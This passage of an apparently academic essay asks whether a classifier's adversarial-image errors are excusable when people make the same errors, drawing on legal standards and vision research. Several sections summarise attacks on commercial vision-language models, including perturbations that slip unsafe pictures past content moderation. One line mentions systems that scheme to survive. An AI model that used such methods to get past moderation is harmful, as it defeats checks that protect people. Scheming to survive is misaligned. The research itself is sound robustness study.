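The network had learned from about 66 million pictures, some 55 times as many as ImageNet offers. It performed as follows:

| Test | Accuracy | Where the errors fell |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 98.75% | 53% within 0.01875 of the boundary, compared with 6% of all pictures |
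| Pixel attack with an L2 budget of 0.15 | 12.86% | At any distance, much like pictures in general |
| Attack on the curve itself, at the most damaging budget | 94.8% | Closer than typical pictures, but farther than ordinary errors |
| The same pixel attack on a network trained with noise | 92.84% | At about the same distances as ordinary errors |

Ordinary errors were mostly excusable. The figures imply an error rate of about 11% for pictures very near the boundary and 0.6% for the rest. The errors caused by the pixel attack were not excusable. Spread evenly, the attack's budget allows each pixel to change by 0.0025 on a scale of 0 to 1, less than the smallest step in an 8-bit image. The network still failed on nearly nine pictures in ten, regardless of how obvious the crossing was.

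When Kindermans and Staats attacked the curve, they allowed only pictures that their program could have drawn. They also recomputed the label after each attack, so the network was not penalized if the curve had really gained a crossing. Under these conditions the attack lost most of its power. Larger changes to the curve did not help the attacker much, since they often changed the true label or turned the curve into an easier example.

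Training with noise had a similar effect. The random noise added to each training picture had an expected L2 size of 4.8, 32 times the largest change the attack was allowed to make, so the network learned to handle slightly altered pictures. Kindermans and Staats conclude that pixel attacks succeed mainly by moving a picture outside the range of realistic ones.

Kindermans and Staats found adversarial errors excusable in two cases, when the attack had to produce realistic pictures and when the network had trained on noise. Even in those two cases, some errors remained far from the boundary, and they accept that these could count as "truly adversarial". A standard network under an ordinary pixel attack made errors that were not excusable by this measure, and these are the errors that made adversarial images famous.

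Their results are also hard to carry over to photographs, partly because nobody can compute the true boundary between cats and dogs. At 120 by 120 pixels, the noise-trained network's accuracy fell to 88.52% under an attack with the same change per pixel, and they do not expect the defence to scale indefinitely. They also note that noise training helped much less in earlier work on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

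Human errors might help with that last problem. If many competent viewers get a photograph wrong, it may lie near a boundary that no one can calculate. Kindermans and Staats do not propose this. They say that the network's ordinary errors also look harder to people, but their evidence is a set of printed examples, not a count of human mistakes. Human errors would be an imperfect substitute for the calculation, since a viewer can also get an easy picture wrong because it disappears too soon.

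### The type of mistake

A test score counts a blatant error and a borderline one the same. In *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, Rane (2024) argues that researchers should study the types of mistakes as well as the number. Rane proposes asking whether a mistake was reasonable, and whether a person could understand it, work around it and limit the damage.

Part of the case comes from product liability law. An American court can find a product's design defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer expects. Suppose that two driving systems each misread one sign in a thousand, one in blizzards and the other at random in bright sunshine. The system that fails in sunshine is much more likely to violate a buyer's expectations. Errors that people share will usually be closer to what they expect.

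But Rane's standard is less lenient than it may sound. The reasonable person is more careful than the average person, who may occasionally text while driving. A known weakness does not lower the standard either. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837, a man ignored repeated warnings that his haystack was a fire hazard, and it burned down his neighbour's property. He pleaded that he had not been intelligent enough to see the danger, but the court held him liable. By analogy, Rane argues that a model's reputation for erratic behaviour does not excuse the harm it causes.

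The average error rate in an experiment is an imperfect standard for excusable error, because it may include lapses that a careful viewer would have avoided. This matters little when an image appears for only 71 milliseconds, since being careful doesn't give viewers a longer look. It matters more when they have more time, because a careful viewer who is unsure will look again.

Rane also treats the human standard as a minimum. For police use of algorithms, Rane calls for at least the same limits on behaviour as apply to people, and ideally many more. On that view, people making the same error can help to excuse it but is not enough on its own. Rane's examples concern contracts, accidents and policing, so applying the proposal to altered pictures extends it.

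### Errors that people can foresee

People know a lot about their own weaknesses. Drivers slow down in fog because they know they see badly in it. If a machine fails in the same conditions, the precautions people already take also give some protection against its failures, whereas people would not expect an error that no person would make. This argument from foresight is again a reconstruction, but Selbst supports the part about machines.

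Selbst discusses tools that make recommendations for a person, such as a doctor, to act on. Negligence law assumes that some level of care would have prevented the harm, but many of these tools look for patterns that people cannot see, so users often can't tell whether a recommendation is wrong. Selbst cites a model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The pattern in the hospital data was real, probably because these patients notice breathing problems early and receive emergency treatment, but treating them as low-risk would have been dangerous. The researchers noticed the problem because they had built the model to be interpretable and because asthma obviously affects breathing. Selbst observes that if the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer, doctors would not have known how to interpret the link.

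However, Selbst makes an exception for machine vision. A vision system does something people can already do, so a person can check the result. Anyone who sees the school bus knows that the label "ostrich" is wrong. Selbst's general claim about unforeseeable errors therefore doesn't automatically apply to image classifiers.

A narrower version of the claim still holds. Visual errors that people do not share are easy for them to recognise but hard to predict, while shared errors are easy to predict but hard to recognise, because the picture may also mislead the person checking. Recognising an error only helps if somebody is watching and has time to act, and Selbst notes that people are bad at monitoring a partly automated car and taking over in an emergency.

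Surprise is a poor excuse in law. Selbst finds that AI errors do not fit the established categories of unforeseeable harm. A misdiagnosis, for example, is the sort of injury one would expect from a diagnostic tool, and the patient is the expected victim. Rane makes a similar point with a 1949 American case, *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels*. A young man was cleaning coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lit heater when a rat ran out of one machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. Nobody could have foreseen the rat, but an explosion was a foreseeable result of using gasoline near a flame, and the court held the company liable. Rane argues that erratic behaviour is likewise a foreseeable risk of deploying AI, whatever form it takes.

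Because people can foresee the errors they share with a machine, those errors are easier to guard against, but failing to guard against them is also harder to excuse. If a carmaker knows that its classifier misreads signs in low sun, as drivers do, it is unreasonable to let the car continue at full speed in those conditions, even though the misreading itself may be reasonable.

Whether an error is excusable also depends on who is asking to be excused. Selbst imagines a doctor who relies on a system that attackers have manipulated to classify a malignant mole as benign, and finds it unclear what reasonable care would require of that doctor. In a footnote, Selbst considers research suggesting that adversarial images expose a model's reliance on brittle patterns that people can't understand. If that is right, it seems reasonable to expect the weakness to be fixed, though more probably by the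 maker than by the doctor. The doctor may therefore have a good excuse even if the error still counts as a defect in the product.

### How long the human should get to look

The argument requires people to share the error "under the same limits", and the choice of limits can decide the outcome. Firestone (2020) makes the best case for limiting people to a brief glimpse, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it manages to do in a given situation. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They knew something about gravity, but poor control of their hands had concealed it. Firestone argues for the same caution when comparing people and machines, and recommends three ways to make the comparison fair: give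 machines human limits, give people machine limits, and adapt the task to each.

Adversarial images provide examples of the first two. Some perturbations are too small for an ordinary screen to display, so a viewer's failure to notice them reveals nothing about the mind. Elsayed and colleagues partly addressed this problem by giving their networks an artificial retina. (Firestone writes that people then classify a cat as a dog in a brief exposure, which overstates the small increase in mistakes that the team found.) Zhou and Firestone instead limited people in a way that networks are limited. They showed people patterns that look meaningless but that networks label as, for instance, a crossword puzzle. When people had to choose from a short list of the network's own labels, they picked its answer more often than chance would predict. A network cannot reply that a picture merely resembles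 a crossword puzzle, and people without that option behaved a little more like the network.

Time is another such limit. If the network gets only one pass from input to output, a person with a minute to study the picture has an advantage that has little to do with how either recognises a cat.

Firestone also warns against comparing machines with people at their best. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this bias "anthropofabulation", in which critics examine a machine's performance sceptically but measure it against an inflated idea of human competence. If a test assumes a rested, attentive viewer with perfect eyesight, a classifier might fail it for errors that real people make all the time.

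Comparing people and machines under the same limits does not automatically favour the machine. Firestone describes a study in which nine networks had to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. People found this trivial, and no obvious difference in eyesight, labels or task explained why the networks did so badly. On one problem, people needed about six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million.

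Firestone's proposal is limited as a theory of excuse, though, as he makes fairly clear himself. He aims to compare cognitive processes, which he distinguishes from the engineering goal of building the machines. Placing the same limits on people and machines helps to show whether a network recognises a cat in roughly the way a person does. But someone deciding whether to rely on the network needs to know how it compares with the alternative, which is usually a person working under normal conditions.

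British law on self-driving vehicles takes this approach. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the Secretary of State to frame the principles so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", with the further aim of making roads safer than they would otherwise be. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) describe the driver standard as a "safety ambition". Its details are still being worked out. The UK government's *Automated Vehicles* consultation followed a summer 2025 call for evidence that asked, among other things, how to describe the standard and measure performance. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's June summary, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the principles are mainly meant to guide the Secretary of State in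 deciding which vehicles pass the self-driving test.

The standard of a careful and competent driver partly meets Buckner's worry, because such a driver is neither an idealised human nor an average one. The standard also accounts for the conditions drivers face, including darkness, rain and signs visible only briefly. But the Act supports only part of the argument from shared error. It compares levels of safety, which most naturally means overall results. A vehicle could meet that standard while making some errors that no driver would make, provided it avoided enough of the errors that drivers do make. Addressing Rane's concern with the type of mistake would require a separate rule.

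The standard also applies only to tasks that a human could do. Selbst mentions security software that learns what normal network traffic looks like and flags departures from it, which people could hardly attempt without a computer. There is no competent person's error rate to compare with the software's, so its errors can't be excused on the grounds that people share them.

### A road sign and a scan

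Suppose someone has altered a road sign, and a driver travelling at 50 miles an hour, or about 22 metres a second, can first read it from 50 metres away. The driver has a little over two seconds before passing it, about thirty times the longest exposure in the 2018 experiment, and can glance at it more than once. If people make an error only when an image is shown for 71 milliseconds and then masked, their error would not excuse a machine for misreading this sign.

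Now suppose that a lorry hides the sign until the last ten metres. Less than half a second remains, and even a careful driver might misread it. If tests at that exposure show that competent drivers often misread the sign in the same way, there is a good case that a classifier that saw only those ten metres made a reasonable error. The case is weaker if the classifier could have used the whole approach but its maker designed it to judge from a single image. Limiting people to a single glimpse would then let the maker's design decision excuse the error. Rane describes a legal test that fits this situation, based on whether the maker passed over a reasonable alternative design.

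A radiologist reading a scan that is not urgent can enlarge it, compare it with an earlier one and ask a colleague. Suppose a classifier misses a tumour in 30 of 100 altered scans. Radiologists who see those 30 for a tenth of a second miss the tumour in 25 of them, but at their normal pace they miss it in only 2. If radiologists are held to the brief viewing to match the classifier's limits, the classifier performs much like them, and most of its errors seem excusable. If it is judged against radiologists working at their normal pace, who would otherwise do the job, 28 of the 30 errors have no excuse. In an emergency department where a doctor has to act within a minute, the relevant figure would be how many of the tumours doctors miss when they have a minute to look.

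## The case that human susceptibility excuses little

Even if everyone agreed on how long the human viewer should get to look, there would be reasons to doubt that human susceptibility excuses much. The effect on people is small, and many images that cause machine errors do not affect human judgments at all. An error does the same harm whether or not a person would also have made it, and a human reviewer is likely to miss an error that people tend to make.

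### A slight bias and a changed answer

At a perturbation budget of 2/255, Veerabadran and colleagues moved people's choices 2 points from chance and an unseen network's choices 35 points. A critic can accept that the human effect is real, and that people and the network share a bias, but still deny that this excuses the network, because the network's shift was so much larger.

A defender of the machine can answer that the comparison was unequal, because an attacker with a network's weights can follow its gradient for hundreds of steps, but nobody can run such a search on a brain. The experiments measured how people respond to perturbations designed to fool networks, and the worst perturbation of the same size for a person might mislead them far more.

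However, the team had not used the network behind the 35-point figure to build the perturbations, so they had no gradient for it either. Access to the target therefore cannot by itself explain the gap. The networks they did use were probably much better stand-ins for another network than for a person, and the defender has to rely on that difference.

Recent attacks on commercial vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text, show how much a good stand-in for the victim model can matter. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) tried to make such models describe one photograph as if it were another, chosen at random. Their method covers different parts of the picture, asks a model to describe it each time, and finds the regions where covering changes the description most. It then concentrates the perturbation there, using gradients from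 eight open image encoders. The descriptions come from an open model in the "Proxy" version, so the attacker never contacts the victim, and from the victim itself in the "Victim" version. All the attacks below had a perturbation budget of 16/255.

| Attack | Contact with the victim | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, one substitute model | None | 2–4% | 1–2% | 0–3% |
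| FOA-Attack, several substitutes | None | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| VISTA-Proxy | None | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA-Victim | 121 questions per picture | 97% | 85% | 70% |

The small effect of adversarial images on people may be due as much to the attacks used as to human resistance. Someone who had tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 only with AttackVLM might have thought it almost immune, but a better method raised the success rate to 64% with the same budget and still no access to the model. Similarly, Gaziv and colleagues found that people's answers were stable under perturbations from standard models but not under those from robustly trained ones.

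Querying the victim model added only 4 to 6 points, which could be chance with 100 pairs of pictures. An experimenter can question people too, but their answers are much noisier. Distinguishing a 2-point bias from guessing takes about 2,500 choices, enough to bring the standard error down to one point, so 121 such questions would take about 300,000 choices for a single picture. If the bias were 6 points, which is typical of Experiment 4 across all budgets, each question would take about 280 choices. The total would then be about 34,000, slightly fewer than the 37,344 real choices people made in all of Experiment 4. A crude search on people is therefore laborious but possible, although it would find only the sensitive regions of a picture and not a gradient.

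The argument from access is a good reason not to call people immune to adversarial images, but a much weaker reason to excuse a particular error. If someone eventually builds a perturbation that makes most people see a dog, it may be excusable for a network to label that picture "dog" too. That possibility doesn't excuse the same error on today's picture, which people still correctly call a cat.

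### Failures that leave people untouched

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, laid a grid of nested polygons over photographs, a method inspired by the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. They chose the pattern because it had caused the highest failure rates in some of the models they tested, but they did not calculate it from any network's gradient. Six people sorted the pictures into ten classes without a time limit, seeing 25 pictures at each level of difficulty. The models had the same ten options but classified the whole collection. The figures show the percentage of correct answers as the grid's opacity increased on a scale of 0 to 255.

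| | No mask | 64 | 96 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 100.0 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 93.3 |
| ResNet50 | 99.9 | 89.3 | 52.1 | 26.2 |
| ResNet50, further trained on masked pictures | 99.9 | 99.1 | 97.4 | 87.2 |
| ViT-B-16 | 99.7 | 98.2 | 90.0 | 59.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B-16 | 99.3 | 96.3 | 87.4 | 69.1 |
| DINOv2-B | 100.0 | 99.3 | 95.8 | 86.5 |

At the hardest level, the ordinary ResNet50 got almost three quarters of the pictures wrong, while people got one in fifteen wrong, so human error cannot excuse most of the model's failures.

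People's advantage over better models is much less certain. Zimmerli and colleagues write that people were more robust at every opacity, but their figures support this only at the hardest level. At an opacity of 64, three of the five models did better than people. The human score of 93.3% at 128 represents 140 correct answers out of 150, so even if the answers were independent, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 88%. The comparison also left out the strongest models in the wider study. When all thousand ImageNet classes were available, the same mask made DINOv2-B fail on 60.2% of the pictures it had got right without the mask, compared with only 18.3% for the larger DINOv2-G. The larger model might well match people on the ten-class task.

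Training also made the ResNet50 more resistant to masks. After three passes through a training set in which half the pictures carried a simpler, fainter mask, its score at the hardest level rose from 26.2% to 87.2%. It became less resistant when the mask's colours changed, so it had not learned to ignore masks in general.

These masks are plainly visible, unlike most of the perturbations used against vision-language models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built perturbations using three open encoders and tested them on ten commercial models. The attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average, with rates of 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. It also got unsafe pictures past content moderation. Longer reasoning did not reliably protect the models and sometimes made the attack more effective.

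Results for smaller models vary widely. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), targeted attacks on Phi-3.5-Vision succeeded about 2% of the time at every budget, but attacks on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B succeeded more than 45% of the time at the larger budgets. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) provides some evidence of progress. One attack succeeded about 69% of the time against the two small GPT-4.1 models, but only 33% and 47% of the time against their GPT-5 counterparts. That attack altered the accompanying text as well as the picture, so the improvement may not come entirely from better handling of images.

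Researchers in this area also define success fairly leniently. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy counted an attack as successful if the victim model's description scored at least 0.3 out of 1 for similarity to a description of the target picture. The Proxy version matched at least one of the target's three keywords in 73% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, but all three in only 10% to 19%. Figures from different papers are also hard to compare. M-Attack, an earlier method, scored 96% on GPT-5 in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests but 29.1% on GPT-5.4 in tests by Nie and colleagues, who used different substitute models.

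Neither team tested whether the altered pictures mislead people. The best evidence comes from Veerabadran and colleagues, whose participants made relatively few errors when classifying single pictures perturbed by up to 16/255. Those perturbations came from a different attack, but probably few people would mistake a duck for a piece of rusty metal in the water, one of the confusions that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy produced.

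Someone who defends shared error as an excuse can accept all this, because the excuse covers only errors that people would also make. A long list of other failures shows that it seldom applies, but doesn't make it unsound. The defender can also object that the tests are one-sided, since researchers looked for masks and perturbations that make models fail, while people only had to show that the pictures were still recognisable. A search for pictures that people misread and machines don't would produce another long list, and some distortions already have this effect. This is a good reason not to conclude that people see better in general, but it doesn't excuse a model for errors that people wouldn't make, such as describing a duck as scrap metal.

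### What an error causes

A third objection is that the human comparison leaves out the harm an error does, which matters most. If a self-driving car misreads a stop sign and hits someone, the injury is just as serious even if a human driver might have misread the sign too.

Some errors are so bad that we would not accept them even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 miles an hour on a residential street and killing a pedestrian. One definition of such a catastrophe is a disastrously bad decision on a plausible input, meaning one that we had a right to expect the system to handle. A single catastrophe in use then counts as complete failure, however good the rest of the system's record. Catastrophes in testing harm no one, so developers can search for inputs that cause them and train the system on what they find. Robust training is a version of this for images. However, nobody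 can search every possible input.

A low error rate doesn't solve the problem, as Paul Christiano explains in *Handling adversarial errors* (2016). For some learning systems, we can prove a limit on the total number of mistakes they will make. Such a system may not have learned how to handle some situations, but this does no harm until they occur. The limit doesn't restrict when the mistakes happen or how much harm each does, so a system that makes only one mistake in its lifetime could make it at the stop sign.

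"One mistake" can also mean many bad decisions. The proof requires the system to learn from its errors, which it can do only if someone corrects them. If people review a random 1% of its decisions, the system will make on average 99 uncorrected bad decisions before each corrected one, and all 100 count as a single mistake. A limit of ten mistakes therefore allows about 1,000 bad decisions. If developers train a system for a month and then release a fixed version, the number of bad decisions has no limit, because that version could repeat the same error indefinitely.

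Christiano also gives an example in which one small error produces a wrong answer that is hard to detect. Someone asks a system whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. To check the answer, they ask the same question about each half of the range and see whether the three answers are consistent. They then pick one half at random and split it again, until they reach a single number that they can check by hand. Suppose the system's only error is to count 1 as prime. It then counts 1,008 primes instead of 1,007 and wrongly answers "even". Its answers are still consistent at every stage, so the questioner discovers the error only if the random choices lead to the number 1, which has a probability of 1 in 8,000.

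He recommends designing systems that can withstand a few errors at the worst possible moments, because he sees no good reason to assume they will come at harmless ones. His examples of deliberately timed errors, which he calls outlandish, involve systems that scheme to survive or believe they live in a simulation. Adversarial images are a much more ordinary case. The attacker decides when to show the picture and will naturally choose a moment when a mistake would do serious harm.

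A defender can reply that we let people drive despite the harm they cause, partly because the alternatives are worse or unavailable, and that the same comparison is relevant to machines. If a competent driver would have misread the same sign at the same moment, putting that driver in charge would not have prevented the accident. The definition of a catastrophe also allows for this defense, because it depends on whether we had a right to expect the system to cope. We may not have had that right if no competent person could have read the sign.

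This reply works best when nearly everyone would make the error. If one driver in five misreads a stop sign, the other four still stop, but a fleet of cars running the same classifier may all drive through. The reply also assumes that the only choice is between this machine and a person. A car could slow down whenever its classifier was unsure, or check the sign against a map. Even when an error is reasonable for the classifier, the car's designer can still have a duty to keep it from hurting anyone.

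### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

A common safeguard is to have a person check the machine's decisions. Suppose a machine misses 5% of dangerous cases, and so does the reviewer. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past both is

$$0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$$

or 25 in every 10,000. If they miss the same cases, 500 in every 10,000 get through, and the reviewer might as well not be there.

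Most real reviewers will fall somewhere in between, depending on how often they miss the cases that the machine has already missed. If they miss 30% of those cases, 150 in every 10,000 get through ($0.05 \times 0.30 = 0.015$), six times as many as with independent misses. The reviewer's overall miss rate could be 5% in all three examples, so an employer who looked only at that figure would not know which one applied.

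The more often people make the same mistake as the machine on the same picture, the more excusable the machine's error seems, but the less likely a human reviewer is to catch it. If two classifiers make the same number of errors and a radiologist checks every scan, a hospital might reasonably prefer the classifier whose errors look absurd to the radiologist, because they are easier to catch than errors that look natural.

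The best answer is that reviewers need not work under the conditions in which people made the same errors as the networks. They can take longer, enlarge the picture or ask for another one. Veerabadran and colleagues' untimed test with pictures of cats and dogs gives a rough idea of how much extra time alone helps. Every adversarial picture had fooled all ten attacked networks, but people named the right animal in 86.5% of them. As reviewers, they would have caught that share of the networks' mistakes, although the perturbation raised their own miss rate by about half. A perturbation budget smaller than 32/255 would probably have less effect.

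A second model may be a much less independent check on this kind of attack than a human reviewer. When Nie and colleagues showed one altered picture to six commercial models, all six described the market scene that the attackers had chosen. An organisation that replaced its human reviewer with a second model could end up with two models that miss mostly the same pictures. A person and a model can also make the same errors, but for small perturbations the present evidence suggests that this is more likely with two models than with a model and a person who has time to look.

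### Where machines already do better

So far, people have mostly been more reliable than machines at recognizing images. In the cases where machines do better, human performance may be too low a standard.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) created six artificial distortions for *LAION-C* that were unlikely to appear even in huge collections of web images. They wanted new distortions because many recent models have already seen ordinary blur and noise in training. Nineteen people, paid bonuses for good performance, viewed distorted photographs in a laboratory for 2.5 seconds each and then had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 classes, so guessing would give about 6%. The percentages below are averages over five levels of distortion, and the model is the one with the highest overall score in the paper's results table.

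| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of other pictures | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 |
| Picture redrawn in short vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 |
| Shifted bands and colours | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 |
| Checkerboard of bright and dark squares | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 |
| Overlapping geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Small patches of other pictures | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |
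| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 |

The overall figure of 55.2% for the "best person" is the average of the best scores on each of the six distortions, though each participant saw only two. This favors people in the comparison, yet the model still leads by 12 points. Its lead comes entirely from the last three distortions, as the best person did better on the first three. The average person was about level with the model on the mosaic and the shifted bands, but 10 points behind on the vertical lines.

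The result for geometric shapes contrasts with the 93% that people scored on the masks of Zimmerli and colleagues. People had unlimited time with those masks and could see through the polygons, whereas the geometric shapes covered between 62% and 93% of the object and people had 2.5 seconds. People can seem immune to a type of distortion but be affected by it when there is more of it and they have less time.

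Some of the model's success may come from clues that people would consider irrelevant. At the highest level, the patches hid about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models used what remained of the background. Such a model might label an image "boat" because it contains water, and then fail when the boat is on a trailer. Li and colleagues also found that people and models tended to make different mistakes, so higher accuracy doesn't mean that the model is just a better version of a human viewer.

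Even so, the pictures must contain more information than people could use. When the team trained another model on these distortions, its accuracy rose to between 67% and 98%, depending on the type. A classifier that got only 53% of the checkerboard pictures right would match the average person, but it would be odd to call that reasonable when an existing model gets 97%. Rane's legal test is whether the maker passed over a reasonable alternative design, and here the better design already exists.

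A high score on LAION-C doesn't justify dropping the human standard elsewhere. GPT-4o scored 54.1%, above the average person and almost level with the composite of the best participants, but Li and colleagues did not calculate their distortions to defeat a particular model. Small calculated perturbations have since misled two models from the same company, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. A buyer who needs a classifier for scenes with harsh patches of light and shade should compare it with the best available model. For pictures that an attacker may have altered by 16/255, a person with time to look is still the more demanding standard.

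## The case that small pixel budgets are an unfair test, and the reply

People are a demanding standard for altered pictures partly because researchers choose alterations that people hardly notice. At the extreme, this makes the comparison empty. If a viewer cannot distinguish an altered picture $x'$ from the original $x$ at all, the viewer will respond to both in the same way, so

$$P(\text{wrong answer} \mid x') = P(\text{wrong answer} \mid x)$$

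The alteration doesn't raise the human error rate. If the test also contains only pictures that people name correctly, people score 100% by construction. The machine can then at best match them, and none of its errors can count as shared.

Invisible perturbations are an unfair way to compare people with machines, because people pass the test without doing anything. They are still a strict but fair test of the classifier, since the picture still shows a cat and the label "dog" is wrong. A whistle too high for people to hear is a similar case. If a dog turns its head at the sound and the person beside it doesn't, that doesn't show that the person has better self-control. But if a burglar can use the whistle to call a guard dog away from a gate, the dog's owner has a real problem, even though people can't hear the sound.

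The premise is also rarely completely true. Veerabadran and colleagues found that even a change of 2/255 can slightly sway people's choices while they feel they are choosing arbitrarily. The argument holds fully only for changes that have no effect on people's choices, such as those too small for a screen to display.

Excusing the machine's errors on invisible changes requires a reason other than that people make the same errors. One possible reason is that the network has responded to something real that people miss. Another is that the test doesn't represent a danger anyone faces.

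### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the network responds to something real. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so a network will use any pattern that helps to predict the label. If a faint texture predicts "cat" as well as ears and a tail do, training does not favor the ears and tail.

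They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to average zero. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho \quad\text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each picture:

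$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\right] \ge \gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Suppose a fine texture raises certain pixel values by 0.01 on average in pictures of cats and lowers them by 0.01 in pictures of dogs. A model that averaged over enough of these pixels could predict the animal very well. But a budget of 8/255 lets an attacker move each value by up to 0.031, more than enough to reverse the pattern.

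To show that such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They took a photograph of a cat, for example, perturbed it slightly until a standard network classified it as a dog, and relabelled it "dog". They did this to the whole collection, choosing the new labels at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, where each class was assigned one new label and so every cat might become a dog. They then trained a new network on each version and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

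| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed photographs, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would be right 10% of the time. A person trained on the relabelled pictures would learn nothing useful from the random version, and would learn to call cats dogs from the fixed version. The new networks nevertheless learned to label real dogs correctly, so the perturbations must have contained information about real dogs.

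In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started from unrelated photographs and adjusted each one until a robustly trained network represented it in nearly the same way as a chosen training picture. The new set therefore kept mainly the features that the robust network used. Networks trained on it in the ordinary way, without any attacks in the training, became fairly resistant to them. This suggests that some of the vulnerability comes from the photographs rather than the training method.

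The theory also explains transfer. Two networks that learn from similar photographs will pick up similar fragile patterns, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on five network designs and found that perturbations made for the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the relabelled pictures.

They conclude that adversarial images are a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon", because people decide which changes should be irrelevant. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) draws a similar lesson and suggests that people may miss the patterns because their eyesight is too coarse or they cannot take in fine detail spread across a whole picture.

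This is a good answer to the charge that the network has learned nothing about dogs, but a poor excuse for the wrong label. The feel of the paper is real evidence that a banknote is genuine, and a cashier who relies on it may be right almost every time, but will still accept a forgery printed on the right paper. Similarly, the texture predicts "dog" in ordinary photographs, but in this one an attacker added it, and the cat is in plain view. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that the error is excusable. They also describe an artificial problem in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, yet ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile one. A classifier therefore does not always need to rely on fragile patterns to be accurate.

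### Bugs, leaks and interference

Three months later, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) brought together critics and the original team. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fooled one network but did not transfer to others. A new network trained on the perturbed, relabelled images did not learn to classify ordinary photographs. These perturbations exploited quirks of a particular classifier and contained no useful pattern.

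Ilyas and colleagues accept this. They claim only that useful fragile patterns exist, and that networks will remain vulnerable as long as nothing discourages them from using such patterns. Both kinds of adversarial image exist, and the experiments do not show how common each is under a normal attack. Anyone defending a particular error on the ground that the network detected a real pattern would have to show that the perturbation contained one. If the perturbation also fooled independently trained networks, that would be some evidence that it did.

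Another objection, from *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), is that a perturbation towards "dog" might add faint traces of the sturdier features that robust networks also use, and the new network might learn from those. Goh estimated that they could account for at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy in the version with random labels. Leakage is less likely to explain the result in the version with a fixed rule, because the strong visible features there all point to the wrong class and should outweigh any faint traces of the right one. The 43.7% accuracy in the fixed-rule version is therefore better evidence for fragile patterns than the 63.3% in the random-label version. Any leakage might also help explain why Veerabadran and colleagues found that people lean slightly in the predicted direction.

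A more recent theory could undermine this excuse. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) starts from the idea that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its internal activity. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another. Networks appear to store more features than that by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This works because few features are active in any one picture, so the overlaps seldom matter.

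An attacker can make them matter. If the perturbation raises feature $i$ by $a_i$, and that feature overlaps with "dog" by $c_i$, the apparent rise in "dog" is

$$\sum_i a_i c_i$$

If 100 features each rise by 0.1 and each has an overlap of 0.1, each contributes only 0.01, but together they contribute 1. This arithmetic resembles Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, except that the small contributions come from features inside the network rather than directly from pixels.

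Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructed them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was active. Across 30 such networks, vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from one marked dip. Robust training also reduced superposition, and features overlapped about twice as much on average in the standard networks as in the robust ones. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of robust training. They also had to measure superposition indirectly, by how well a second network could separate ResNet18's activity into features. The result fitted the theory, but the evidence is much weaker than for the small networks.

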